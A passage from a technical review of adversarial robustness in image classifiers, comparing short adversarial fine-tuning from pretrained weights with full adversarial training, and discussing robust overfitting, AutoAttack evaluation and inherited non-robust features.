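| | From scratch, single-step attack | ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 43.5% | 12 h |
| | Fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 h |
| | Fine-tuning, billion-image pretraining | ResNet-50 | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 h |

Fine-tuning improved clean accuracy most consistently, beating every from-scratch method on all three datasets. The results for robust accuracy were mixed. Fine-tuning was 5.9 points ahead of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points ahead for the same network on CIFAR-100, but two points behind on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it also had lower robust accuracy than the gradient-reuse method of Shafahi and colleagues. Raising the perturbation limit in fine-tuning to 10/255 nearly closed that gap, with 25.12% robust accuracy at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy to 66.57%.

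The last ImageNet row shows how much the starting model matters. That model was pretrained on about a billion weakly labelled images but fine-tuned only on the ordinary ImageNet training set. With the same architecture and fine-tuning time, robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the extra 500,000 images added only 1.1 points.

### What differs between the two routes

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network and the PGD baseline have different depths. The baseline's accuracy and its time of 5,418 minutes also match figures Shafahi and colleagues published a year earlier, so Jeddi and colleagues apparently did not time both methods on the same hardware. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the compared networks share an architecture, fine-tuning's advantage in robust accuracy is smaller or negative.

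The 486 minutes also exclude pretraining. For WRN-28-10, the CIFAR-100 results list clean training separately at about 750 minutes. With pretraining included, fine-tuning takes about 1,236 minutes, compared with 5,000 for PGD training, which makes it about four times as fast rather than ten.

The table also includes faster options than ten-epoch fine-tuning. Reusing perturbations between epochs took 134 minutes on CIFAR-10 and came within a point of the fine-tuned model's robust accuracy. On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours instead of 32. Its robust accuracy was half a point higher, but its clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower.

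### Robust overfitting and the weak baseline

More seriously, the baseline was probably well below what adversarial training from scratch can achieve. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this decline *robust overfitting*. Clean training seldom has this problem, so practitioners are used to training for as long as their compute allows.

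Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets, here converted from their error rates:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is *early stopping*, keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. With early stopping, plain PGD training of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 reached 57.7% against 20-step PGD, or 56.8% against a slightly stronger implementation of the attack. That is five or six points above Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuned model with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues' from-scratch figures of 20.50% and 22.50% are close to the 21.4% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training. Early stopping raised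 that to 28.1%, well above the fine-tuned model's 23.29%. The networks and attacks in the CIFAR-100 comparison may not match exactly.

These early-stopped figures are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test set. When they instead chose the epoch for a ResNet-18 using 1,000 held-out training images, robust accuracy was 53.1% rather than 53.3%, so choosing on the test set explains almost none of the gap.

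Rice and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that the shape of the schedule prevents overfitting. They tried several schedules that lowered the learning rate more smoothly, but all of them still led to robust overfitting, and none reached as high a peak as the ordinary schedule with one sudden cut. This suggests that the fast decay works mainly because it ends adversarial training early. If so, Jeddi and colleagues compared a model that had effectively stopped early with models that had not. That would also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found almost no difference in robustness between random and clean-trained starts.

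Jeddi and colleagues used their 500,000 extra CIFAR-10 images only for clean pretraining, because they considered adversarial training on so many images impractical. Yair Carmon and colleagues had already done it with a WRN-28-10, and Croce and Hein measured that model's robust accuracy at 59.53% under AutoAttack. Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 52.8% under PGD, a much weaker test. A large clean dataset can therefore improve the starting weights, but extra images seem to improve robustness more when the adversarial phase includes them.

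### The missing AutoAttack test

Jeddi and colleagues treated resistance to PGD as a kind of certified robustness, following the view that no other gradient-based attack does substantially better. They did not use AutoAttack, which had appeared nine months earlier and had already shown this view to be wrong. There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for their fine-tuned models.

Similar models give an estimate of the likely drop. When Croce and Hein tested three of the from-scratch methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.98% to 44.83%, from 46.06% to 43.21% and from 46.19% to 41.47%. Models fine-tuned from clean weights don't appear to lose more. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adversarially fine-tuned three transformer image classifiers on CIFAR-10, starting from ImageNet weights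 with no robustness. The models' AutoAttack scores were two to three points below their 20-step PGD scores, for example 41.16% against 43.60% for ViT-B.

If Jeddi and colleagues' model lost two to five points, its true robust accuracy would be roughly 47% to 50%. An early-stopped model from Rice and colleagues scored 53.42% under AutoAttack, though it may be a larger network.

### A standard start against three kinds of attack

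Croce and Hein (2022) tested short fine-tuning more directly in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. They wanted one CIFAR-10 model to withstand perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 12 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. Joint robust accuracy is the share of images on which the model withstands all three kinds of attack.

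The obvious way to train such a model is to run all three attacks on each image and train on the most damaging one, which takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein avoid most of this cost by training only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, with one of the two for each batch of images. A linear classifier that withstands both kinds also withstands every weighted average of an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ perturbation. Those averages include all ℓ2 perturbations up to a length of about

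$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times \tfrac{8}{255}} \approx 0.61 ,$$

which is more than the required 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but in their tests the networks trained this way resisted ℓ2 attacks about as well as networks that had trained on them. The method picks the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack with probability

$$P(p) = \frac{\mathrm{err}_p}{\mathrm{err}_1 + \mathrm{err}_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\},$$

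where err_p is the model's current error rate on training images under that attack. The attack that does more damage therefore gets more of the training.

Croce and Hein applied this method to two pretrained PreAct ResNet-18 networks, one trained on clean images and the other with ℓ∞ adversarial training. They also used it to train the same architecture from random weights for 80 epochs.

| Adversarial epochs in this phase | Standard start: clean | Standard start: joint robust | Robust start: clean | Robust start: joint robust |
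|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 29.8% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 33.4% | 83.0% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 36.9% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| 15 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 84.6% | 43.2% |

Training from random weights gave 81.9% clean and 42.4% joint robust accuracy. After ten epochs, the run that started from a standard model was 6.5 points behind on clean accuracy and 5.5 points behind on robust accuracy. After fifteen, it had nearly caught up on robustness but not on clean accuracy. This comparison is fairer than the one by Jeddi and colleagues because both runs use the same network and training method, the evaluation uses stronger attacks, and Croce and Hein kept the most robust epoch of the from-scratch run.

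Fine-tuning from the robust model needed only five epochs to match training from scratch. With 15 epochs, it came close even to full training with all three attacks, which Croce and Hein report as 43.3% in the text and 44.0% ± 0.7 in their results table. However, the robust model had already undergone ℓ∞ training. If that training also took 80 epochs, the total is 95 adversarial epochs, more than the from-scratch run with the same method.

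The experiment still doesn't refute the ten-epoch claim outright. Withstanding three kinds of attack is harder than withstanding one, and ResNet-18 has far less capacity than a wide residual network. Croce and Hein also began at the highest learning rate, with no slow start, and cut it by a factor of ten after each third of the run. The clean-trained model lost 28 points of clean accuracy in three epochs, and longer runs recovered only part of that. The slow start was meant to prevent this kind of forgetting, so a gentler schedule might have done better, though nobody seems to have tested it.

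### What the ten-epoch result still supports

Later work confirms that adversarial fine-tuning from clean weights produces models that are robust to AutoAttack, but it doesn't repeat the ten-epoch comparison. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for 40 epochs and trained no models from scratch. They kept the learning rate high until epoch 35, then cut it twice and stopped at epoch 40, which is roughly the right stopping point based on the results of Rice and colleagues.

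Their main finding is that only a small share of the weights has to change. They ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, returned to the pretrained model, and updated only those weights, about 5% of the total. For ViT-B, this gave 41.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 41.16% from full fine-tuning, but clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 82.55%. On the other two transformers, robust accuracy was two to three points lower than with full fine-tuning. The choice of weights matters a great deal, since updating a random 5% left ViT-B with only 11.92% accuracy against 20-step PGD.

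Most of the pretrained weights can stay fixed, which is consistent with the view that adversarial fine-tuning makes a limited correction. This is not direct evidence of purification, because a small number of weights can still change a lot. Sparse updates also save almost no training time. A 40-epoch run took 4.84 hours with them and 4.86 without, because the attack and the gradients still go through the whole network.

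Single-step attacks take less compute than PGD and could shorten adversarial fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that they made fine-tuned models nearly as robust as PGD did, with a similar pattern under AutoAttack on two datasets. Clean accuracy may also have room to improve. *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) describes a method that limits how far the network's internal representations can change. It gave a better balance of clean accuracy and AutoAttack robustness than existing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

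The ImageNet result is the best guide to what ten epochs can do for a developer who already has a good model. Compared with training from scratch, fine-tuning ResNet-50 took about a ninth of the time and gave robust accuracy two points lower and clean accuracy 1.5 points higher. Starting from a better pretrained model more than made up for the lost robustness. On CIFAR, the evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning quickly produces moderate robustness, but not that it matches adversarial training from scratch with early stopping. Testing that would require training one network both ways on the same hardware, with early stopping for both runs and AutoAttack for the final test.

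## Full-length adversarial training from clean ImageNet weights

The ten-epoch experiments changed both the initial weights and the length of adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) first changed only the initial weights, keeping adversarial training at 50 epochs, and later trained for longer, still starting from clean weights. They also fixed two weaknesses of the earlier comparison by keeping the most robust epoch of each run, chosen on 4,000 separate images, and using AutoAttack for the final test.

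Starting from clean weights rather than random ones raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points in all six networks tested. However, the clean weights came from a large amount of earlier training, and the runs from random weights got no extra compute to match.

### Changing only the initial weights

The six networks combine three architectures with two kinds of *stem*, the first layers, which turn pixels into internal features. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S works on patches like a transformer but processes them with convolutions. The standard stem cuts the image into separate patches in one step, whereas the convolutional stem uses several small, overlapping filters. All six networks have 22 to 29 million parameters.

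In the basic setting, Singh and colleagues trained with a limit of 4/255, two attack steps, and random cropping as the only data augmentation (random alteration of the training images). They then replaced the random initial weights with those of a network fully trained on clean ImageNet images, added heavier augmentation, and finally extended the run to 300 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack after each change.

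| Network | Random start, 50 epochs | Clean start, 50 epochs | Clean start, heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | Clean start, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
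| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting from clean weights also raised accuracy on ordinary images, by 4.9 to 8.4 points, and made most of the networks more accurate under attacks they were not trained on. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 2, for example, rose from 28.9% to 42.4%. The exception was ViT-S with the standard stem, which lost one point under ℓ2 attacks and 2.5 points under ℓ1 attacks.

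### Why a clean start might help

A network trained on clean images already has a low loss on them. Singh and colleagues argue that this helps early in adversarial training, when a randomly initialised network has to learn to recognise objects and resist attacks at the same time. Adversarial training from random weights can fail completely on ImageNet, much as the small networks of Mądry and colleagues ended up predicting a single class. Consistent with this explanation, the largest gains came from ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt, which are known to be harder to train than the ordinary ConvNeXt.

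Starting from clean weights also made heavy augmentation usable, including blending two images and their labels (MixUp), pasting part of one image into another (CutMix), erasing random regions, and applying random distortions. Earlier researchers had reported that vision transformers collapsed under adversarial training with such augmentation, or had introduced it gradually to avoid collapse. When Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt, training failed from random weights, but they could use it from the first epoch when they started from clean weights.

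Augmentation added about five points of robust accuracy for the two ordinary ConvNeXts, as much as starting from clean weights did. For the other four networks, it changed robust accuracy by less than half a point within 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues think these architectures need longer training before they benefit, because augmentation makes the task harder.

The ablation supports the practical advice better than it supports the mechanism. Clean weights provide both useful features and a low initial loss, and either could explain the gain. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, for instance, the features would need only a small correction. Most of the clean networks had also been trained with heavy augmentation, so a run labelled "clean start, basic augmentation" may still have benefited indirectly from heavy augmentation.

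### More pretraining data

Singh and colleagues tested whether better clean weights would improve robustness further. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, ConvNeXt-T was 0.2 points more robust than when it started from ordinary ImageNet weights, and the larger ViT-B was 0.4 points less robust. After 300 epochs, ConvNeXt-T was 0.3 points less robust. Clean accuracy was slightly higher in all three cases.

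This seems to conflict with the result of Jeddi and colleagues, whose ImageNet model gained 7.5 points from pretraining on a billion images. But they ran adversarial training for only ten epochs, and a short run probably depends more on the quality of the initial weights. The perturbation limits also differ, as do the sizes of the pretraining datasets, by a large margin, so we can't tell from these two results which factor matters.

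Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that weights pretrained on larger datasets are a better starting point than random weights and speed up adversarial training. This is compatible with the ImageNet-21k result because they compared the pretrained weights with random ones, not with a good model trained on ordinary ImageNet.

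The kind of pretraining may also matter. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) summarises mixed evidence from earlier work. Models pretrained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet-21k images ended up about as robust as models trained from scratch, while weights from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, made some configurations worse.

### How long adversarial training has to last

Extending adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs raised robust accuracy by a further 2.0 to 5.7 points. The ordinary ConvNeXts gained the least, and the isotropic ConvNeXt with the standard stem gained the most. These networks all started from clean weights and used heavy augmentation, so the results don't show how much a randomly initialized network would gain from the longer training.

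They do show that adversarial training from clean weights could still bring gains after 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues say that earlier short fine-tuning of clean models, including that of Jeddi and colleagues, had not reached the robustness of full adversarial training. Their own recipe uses clean weights as a better starting point for a full run, and they don't propose using them to cut training to a few epochs.

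In an earlier ImageNet experiment, described in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) compared many architectures quickly by starting from clean-trained models and running 16 epochs of adversarial training with a single attack step. They chose the clean start because it improved clean accuracy in such short runs. ConvNeXt-T reached 37.9% robust accuracy, compared with 46.2% for a version they trained adversarially for 100 epochs. This gap of about eight points is large, though the recipes may differ in more than length.

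The 16-epoch figure is also close to the 37.1% that Singh and colleagues got from random weights in 50 epochs with two attack steps. By the K + 1 rule, the short run took 32 passes per training image and the longer one took 150. So a short run from clean weights can match a moderately long run from random weights, at least when the longer run uses a basic recipe. The match is approximate because Croce and Hein tested on only 1,000 images and used only part of AutoAttack.

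### The missing equal-compute run

The 150 passes per image don't include clean pretraining. Singh and colleagues could download clean weights for the networks with the standard stem. None existed for the convolutional stem, so they combined a randomly initialized stem with downloaded weights for the other layers and trained the small networks for another 100 epochs on clean images. This phase alone adds 100 passes per image. The total of 250 passes would have been enough for 83 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, rather than the 50 these networks received.

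Including the training of the downloaded weights makes the imbalance larger. If that training took 300 clean epochs, a common length for these architectures, the total for a standard-stem network would be 450 passes per image, enough for 150 adversarial epochs from scratch. Singh and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their ablation therefore shows that a clean start helps someone who already has the weights, but not that clean pretraining is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

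The from-scratch runs also used a weak recipe. Edoardo Debenedetti, Vikash Sehwag and Prateek Mittal had trained a ConvNeXt-T, apparently from random weights, for 110 epochs with one attack step (220 passes per image) and light augmentation. Singh and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 44.4%, seven points above their own from-scratch run and nearly three points above their clean start with basic augmentation. Their clean start beat it only with heavy augmentation, reaching 46.5%. For this architecture, much of the benefit of clean weights may therefore come from the stronger augmentation they make possible.

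### A 300-epoch run from scratch

The advantage of starting from clean weights may not last through a long run, judging by the comparison with a larger transformer, ViT-B. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, Francesco Croce and Sven Gowal trained a ViT-B adversarially for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, again apparently from random weights. It was the most robust ImageNet model before the work of Singh and colleagues, who compare it with their own. All of these runs used two attack steps.

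| Network | Start | Adversarial epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Random (apparently) | 300 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B | Clean | 50 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Clean | 50 | 74.4% | 52.6% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Clean | 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% |

With the same architecture, 50 epochs of adversarial training from clean weights came within 3.5 points of 300 epochs from scratch, with a sixth of the adversarial compute. That is a good result for a developer with limited resources, but the 300-epoch run was still better on both measures.

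The 250-epoch model is 1.2 points more robust than the one trained from scratch, but unlike that model, it has a convolutional stem, which added 2.6 points at 50 epochs. If the stem added about as much at 250 epochs, a plain ViT-B from clean weights would have reached only about 52%, slightly below the from-scratch model. This is a rough estimate, and the two groups' recipes differ in other ways. Still, it is no evidence that clean weights improve a ViT-B's final robustness once adversarial training is long enough, and it agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's nearly equal results for the two starting points on CIFAR-10.

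### Where the leading ImageNet models start

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* reproduces the leaderboard's ImageNet ranking at 4/255. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to March 2025, so newer models may have overtaken the ones listed.

First place, with 59.68% robust accuracy, belongs to a Swin-L, a large transformer that processes the image at several scales. Xu and colleagues trained it with MIMIR, which starts from neither random nor clean-trained weights in its classification phase. An earlier phase hides 75% of each image's patches and perturbs the visible ones so as to make the image harder to reconstruct. The network has to rebuild the original, unperturbed image. With x_re as the reconstruction, z as the internal representation and δ as the perturbation, training minimises

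$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mse}}(x, x_{re}) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta, z).$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the *mutual information* I between the perturbed input and the representation, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. This is meant to make the network discard the perturbation and keep the content of the image. Xu and colleagues then add a randomly initialised classification layer and fine-tune the network. The baseline weights therefore come from adversarial pretraining without labels.

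A Swin-L from Liu and colleagues is second, with 59.56%. It probably started from pretrained weights too, since they found that pretrained weights are a better start than random ones. The third and fourth entries, MeanSparse and MixedNUTS, modify or combine existing trained models, so they add no evidence about initial weights. A large ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues is seventh, with 57.70%. It presumably follows their published recipe, in which all the main models start from clean ImageNet weights.

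The order at the top is weak evidence about which starting point is better. RobustBench tests on 5,000 images, and Xu and colleagues' Swin-L leads Liu and colleagues' by only six of them. With the smaller Swin-B, Liu and colleagues lead by 13 images, 56.16% to 55.90%.

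## Non-robust features carried over from ImageNet pretraining

Singh and colleagues got more robust models by starting from clean ImageNet weights, but they then trained every model in their comparison adversarially for at least 50 epochs. With ordinary training throughout, starting from clean ImageNet weights can make a model less robust. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared models fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with models trained from scratch, with no adversarial training in the main comparison. They concluded that the fine-tuned models inherit non-robust features from ImageNet. Adversarial fine-tuning from such weights would have to remove those features, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does.

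### Accuracy with and without an ImageNet start

The main experiment uses ResNet-18 and seven target datasets. Six are collections of photographs, such as CIFAR-10 and Pets (breeds of cats and dogs). Zhang and colleagues made the seventh, Alphabet, by shifting images of the 26 letters and adding random noise. For each dataset, they trained one network from random weights and fine-tuned another from ImageNet weights, then attacked both with ten steps of PGD.

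The reported perturbation limit is 0.5, without a unit. It almost certainly refers to the 0 to 255 brightness scale, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a limit of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The limit is then 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255, so even the better scores here are weak evidence of robustness at the limits used in the earlier comparisons.

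| Dataset | From scratch: clean | From scratch: PGD | From scratch: AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: PGD | Fine-tuned: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% | 40.23% | 5.61% | 89.78% | 15.70% | 1.04% |
| NICO | 81.29% | 53.45% | 13.06% | 94.27% | 28.33% | 5.57% |
| Flowers | 61.29% | 55.96% | 3.48% | 91.98% | 27.86% | 11.35% |
| Cars | 74.54% | 53.61% | 3.46% | 81.25% | 18.57% | 2.46% |
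| Food | 74.52% | 28.24% | 2.45% | 78.93% | 22.30% | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 57.33% | 18.61% | 95.54% | 1.34% | 0.41% |
| Alphabet | 100.00% | 99.92% | 99.69% | 99.94% | 2.90% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on Pets, NICO, Flowers, Cars and Food, and left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet. Accuracy under PGD fell on all seven. Because the two routes differ so much in clean accuracy, Zhang and colleagues also report a *decline ratio*, the share of clean accuracy that the attack destroys:

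$$\text{decline ratio} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

On Pets, the relative drop is (60.62 − 40.23)/60.62, or about 34%, for the network trained from scratch and (89.78 − 15.70)/89.78, or about 83%, for the fine-tuned network.

Zhang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models do worse by every criterion, but their results contain two exceptions. On Flowers, the fine-tuned model is more accurate under AutoAttack. On Food, it is slightly more accurate under a single-step attack with a limit of 2.0 (4.97% against 4.29%).

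The Flowers result points to a larger problem with the PGD figures. The from-scratch Flowers model kept 39.31% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 2.0, but only 3.48% under AutoAttack at 0.5. Any perturbation within 0.5 is also within 2.0, so PGD overestimated the model's robustness at 2.0 by more than 35 points. The vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein described may be the reason.

Under AutoAttack, training from scratch keeps a large advantage only on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, the two datasets where ImageNet weights did not really improve clean accuracy. On four of the others, the advantage shrinks to between one and eight points and both models are close to failure. On Flowers, the pretrained model does better.

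Training only the last layer on top of the ImageNet features did even worse. None of these models kept more than 10.34% accuracy under PGD, and accuracy was zero on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet.

### Three tests of inheritance

A fine-tuned model could be fragile even if it inherited no brittle patterns from pretraining, for example because it learned new ones from the target data. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the ImageNet model in the fine-tuned one.

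They began by comparing internal representations, using *canonical correlation analysis*. Let L₁ and L₂ contain the responses of two networks' neurons to the same images, with one row per image. The method looks for weightings z and s of the neurons that make the combined responses agree as closely as possible:

$$\rho = \max_{z,s}\frac{\langle L_1 z,\, L_2 s\rangle}{\|L_1 z\|\,\|L_2 s\|}.$$

It then searches for further, independent combinations in the same way and averages the correlations. On most datasets, the fine-tuned network was more similar to the ImageNet network than to the one trained from scratch. This is good evidence that much of the ImageNet representation survives fine-tuning. But the measure does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, so the surviving features could all be useful, robust ones.

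The next test uses *universal adversarial perturbations*. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation v is one fixed pattern that makes a model f assign most images to a chosen class c:

$$f(x+v) = c \quad \text{for most images } x.$$

For the Alphabet model trained from scratch, the pattern for the letter A had visible edges of an A. The fine-tuned model's pattern looked like noise, yet given only this pattern, the model classified it as an A with 100% confidence. Zhang and colleagues then applied the pattern to earlier versions of the fine-tuned model. It already worked very well at the beginning of fine-tuning, when the network had seen few letters.

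The early success makes it unlikely that the model learned the sensitivity gradually from the target data. However, the timing doesn't show which ImageNet features are responsible, and the test covers only Alphabet, whose images look nothing like ImageNet's.

Zhang and colleagues' most informative test used universal perturbations built on the ImageNet model before any fine-tuning. On the other target datasets, these perturbations clearly lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected the models trained from scratch. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that *AdvEncoder*, a later attack of the same kind, also remained effective after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

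This test comes close to showing inheritance, but it lacks one control, a model fine-tuned from a different ImageNet network. The from-scratch models differ from the fine-tuned ones in two ways, because they didn't start from the attacked weights and never trained on ImageNet. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the direction of an attack depends on the data and not on the initial weights, so the same perturbations might also fool the control model. The test also doesn't measure how much of the fine-tuned model's weakness against ordinary attacks comes from the inherited features.

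### Larger and smaller effects

The decline ratio tended to be higher for target datasets whose images, as the ImageNet model represents them, lie further from ImageNet's own. With only seven datasets this is a rough pattern. Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply features change under attack:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i'}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty},$$

where f(x) is now the vector of features and x′ ranges over the allowed perturbations of x. On the letter images, the value was 367.4 for features from ImageNet and 32.9 for features learned from Alphabet. The measure grows with the overall scale of the features, so the ratio of eleven may exaggerate the difference.

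Larger fine-tuned networks did better, with the average decline ratio across the seven datasets falling from 81.47% for ResNet-18 to 69.12% for a network about eleven times its size. The corresponding averages for larger networks trained from scratch are missing, so the improvement could be a general benefit of size rather than a sign that larger networks inherit non-robust features less strongly from pretraining.

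The source dataset also affects robustness. Zhang and colleagues pretrained one network on 50,000 images from ten ImageNet animal classes and another on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned both on Pets. The network pretrained on ImageNet had higher clean accuracy (75.91% vs. 62.85%) but lower accuracy under attack (17.03% vs. 26.49%). They attribute this to the richer content of the ImageNet images, though CIFAR-10 images also have far lower resolution.

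### Robustness in the course of ordinary fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, trace the cause to the target data instead. They took a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it in seven ways, from training only the last layer to updating every weight. They tracked the accuracy of 231 fine-tuned models at intervals of a few dozen to a few thousand steps, using five datasets to test attacks and a sixth to test changes in image style. The attack was 15-step PGD with perturbations limited to 1/255.

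Robustness first rose along with clean accuracy, then fell as fine-tuning continued. On Caltech256, a dataset of 256 object classes, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked near 25% at around step 400 and ended near 10%. The early rise is expected because newly added parameters start at random, so the model at first classifies almost nothing correctly. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to the model's growing use of predictive but brittle patterns in the target data. They suspect that features from pretraining are more robust.

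To support this, they analyse a linear classifier with d weakly predictive features, each with mean ηy and variance 1, where y is the label (+1 or −1). Pretraining gives each feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They derive that 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}},$$

which would let a fully fine-tuned model (k = d) rely on weaker and more fragile features. The derivation seems to be wrong, because it treats the added weights as if they acted on new, independent features. Full fine-tuning in this example doubles every weight, which can't change the sign of the output, so the requirement stays at 2.33/√d.

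The experimental curve is also compatible with the model inheriting brittle features from pretraining. As fine-tuning continues, the model could learn new brittle features or put more weight on those it already had, and robustness would fall either way. Li and colleagues did not train any models from scratch, and they acknowledge that the two sources are hard to separate. They suggest tracking attacks built on the pretraining data alongside attacks built on the target data.

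Full fine-tuning and training only the last layer both gave a below-average trade-off between accuracy and robustness on all five datasets, so updating more of the network did not consistently worsen the trade-off. Updating only the bias terms did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and small adapters inside the network did best on the three harder datasets.

### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place

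Research on *bias transfer*, the survival of a pretrained model's biases after fine-tuning, helps explain how an unwanted feature can persist. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear classifier with weights w. For an input x with label y (0 or 1), the gradient of the logistic loss is

$$\nabla_w L = \left(\sigma(w^\top x) - y\right)x,$$

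where σ turns the score into a probability. Every update is therefore a multiple of a training input. If a direction v is perpendicular to all the target images, fine-tuning never changes the classifier's sensitivity to v, however long it runs.

Salman and colleagues found the same kind of persistence in deep networks. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures. After the pretrained models were fine-tuned on other datasets without the square, adding it to test images still caused extra errors. The effect was weaker when all layers could change, and weaker again in architectures other than ResNet-18. ImageNet also has biases of its own. When the researchers overlaid a chain-link pattern on CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of fine-tuned models shifted heavily towards one class, while those of a model trained from scratch did not.

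These biases can often be removed. When Salman and colleagues scattered the yellow square at random over the target images of every class, fine-tuning the whole network eliminated the bias, but training only the last layer did not. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) report in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct inherited biases, often with little loss of performance. Fine-tuned models are also not always more biased than models trained from scratch. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), they relied slightly less on an object's position.

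Salman and colleagues don't consider adversarial training, but their linear example extends to it easily, with a different result. The most damaging perturbation of length ε points along the classifier's own weights, including any part of them that the target images never touch. With step size η, one update on the perturbed input x′ changes the sensitivity to v as follows:

$$w^\top v \;\leftarrow\; \left(1 - \frac{\eta\,\varepsilon\,|\sigma(w^\top x') - y|}{\|w\|}\right) w^\top v.$$

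Adversarial fine-tuning thus shrinks an inherited component of the weights that ordinary fine-tuning would not change. The shrinkage slows once the classifier is confidently correct under attack, because σ(wᵀx′) − y is then close to zero, so a short run could leave some of the inherited sensitivity. A deep network may behave differently, but the example gives some reason to expect adversarial fine-tuning to affect features that the target data alone would not.

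### Evidence from adversarial fine-tuning

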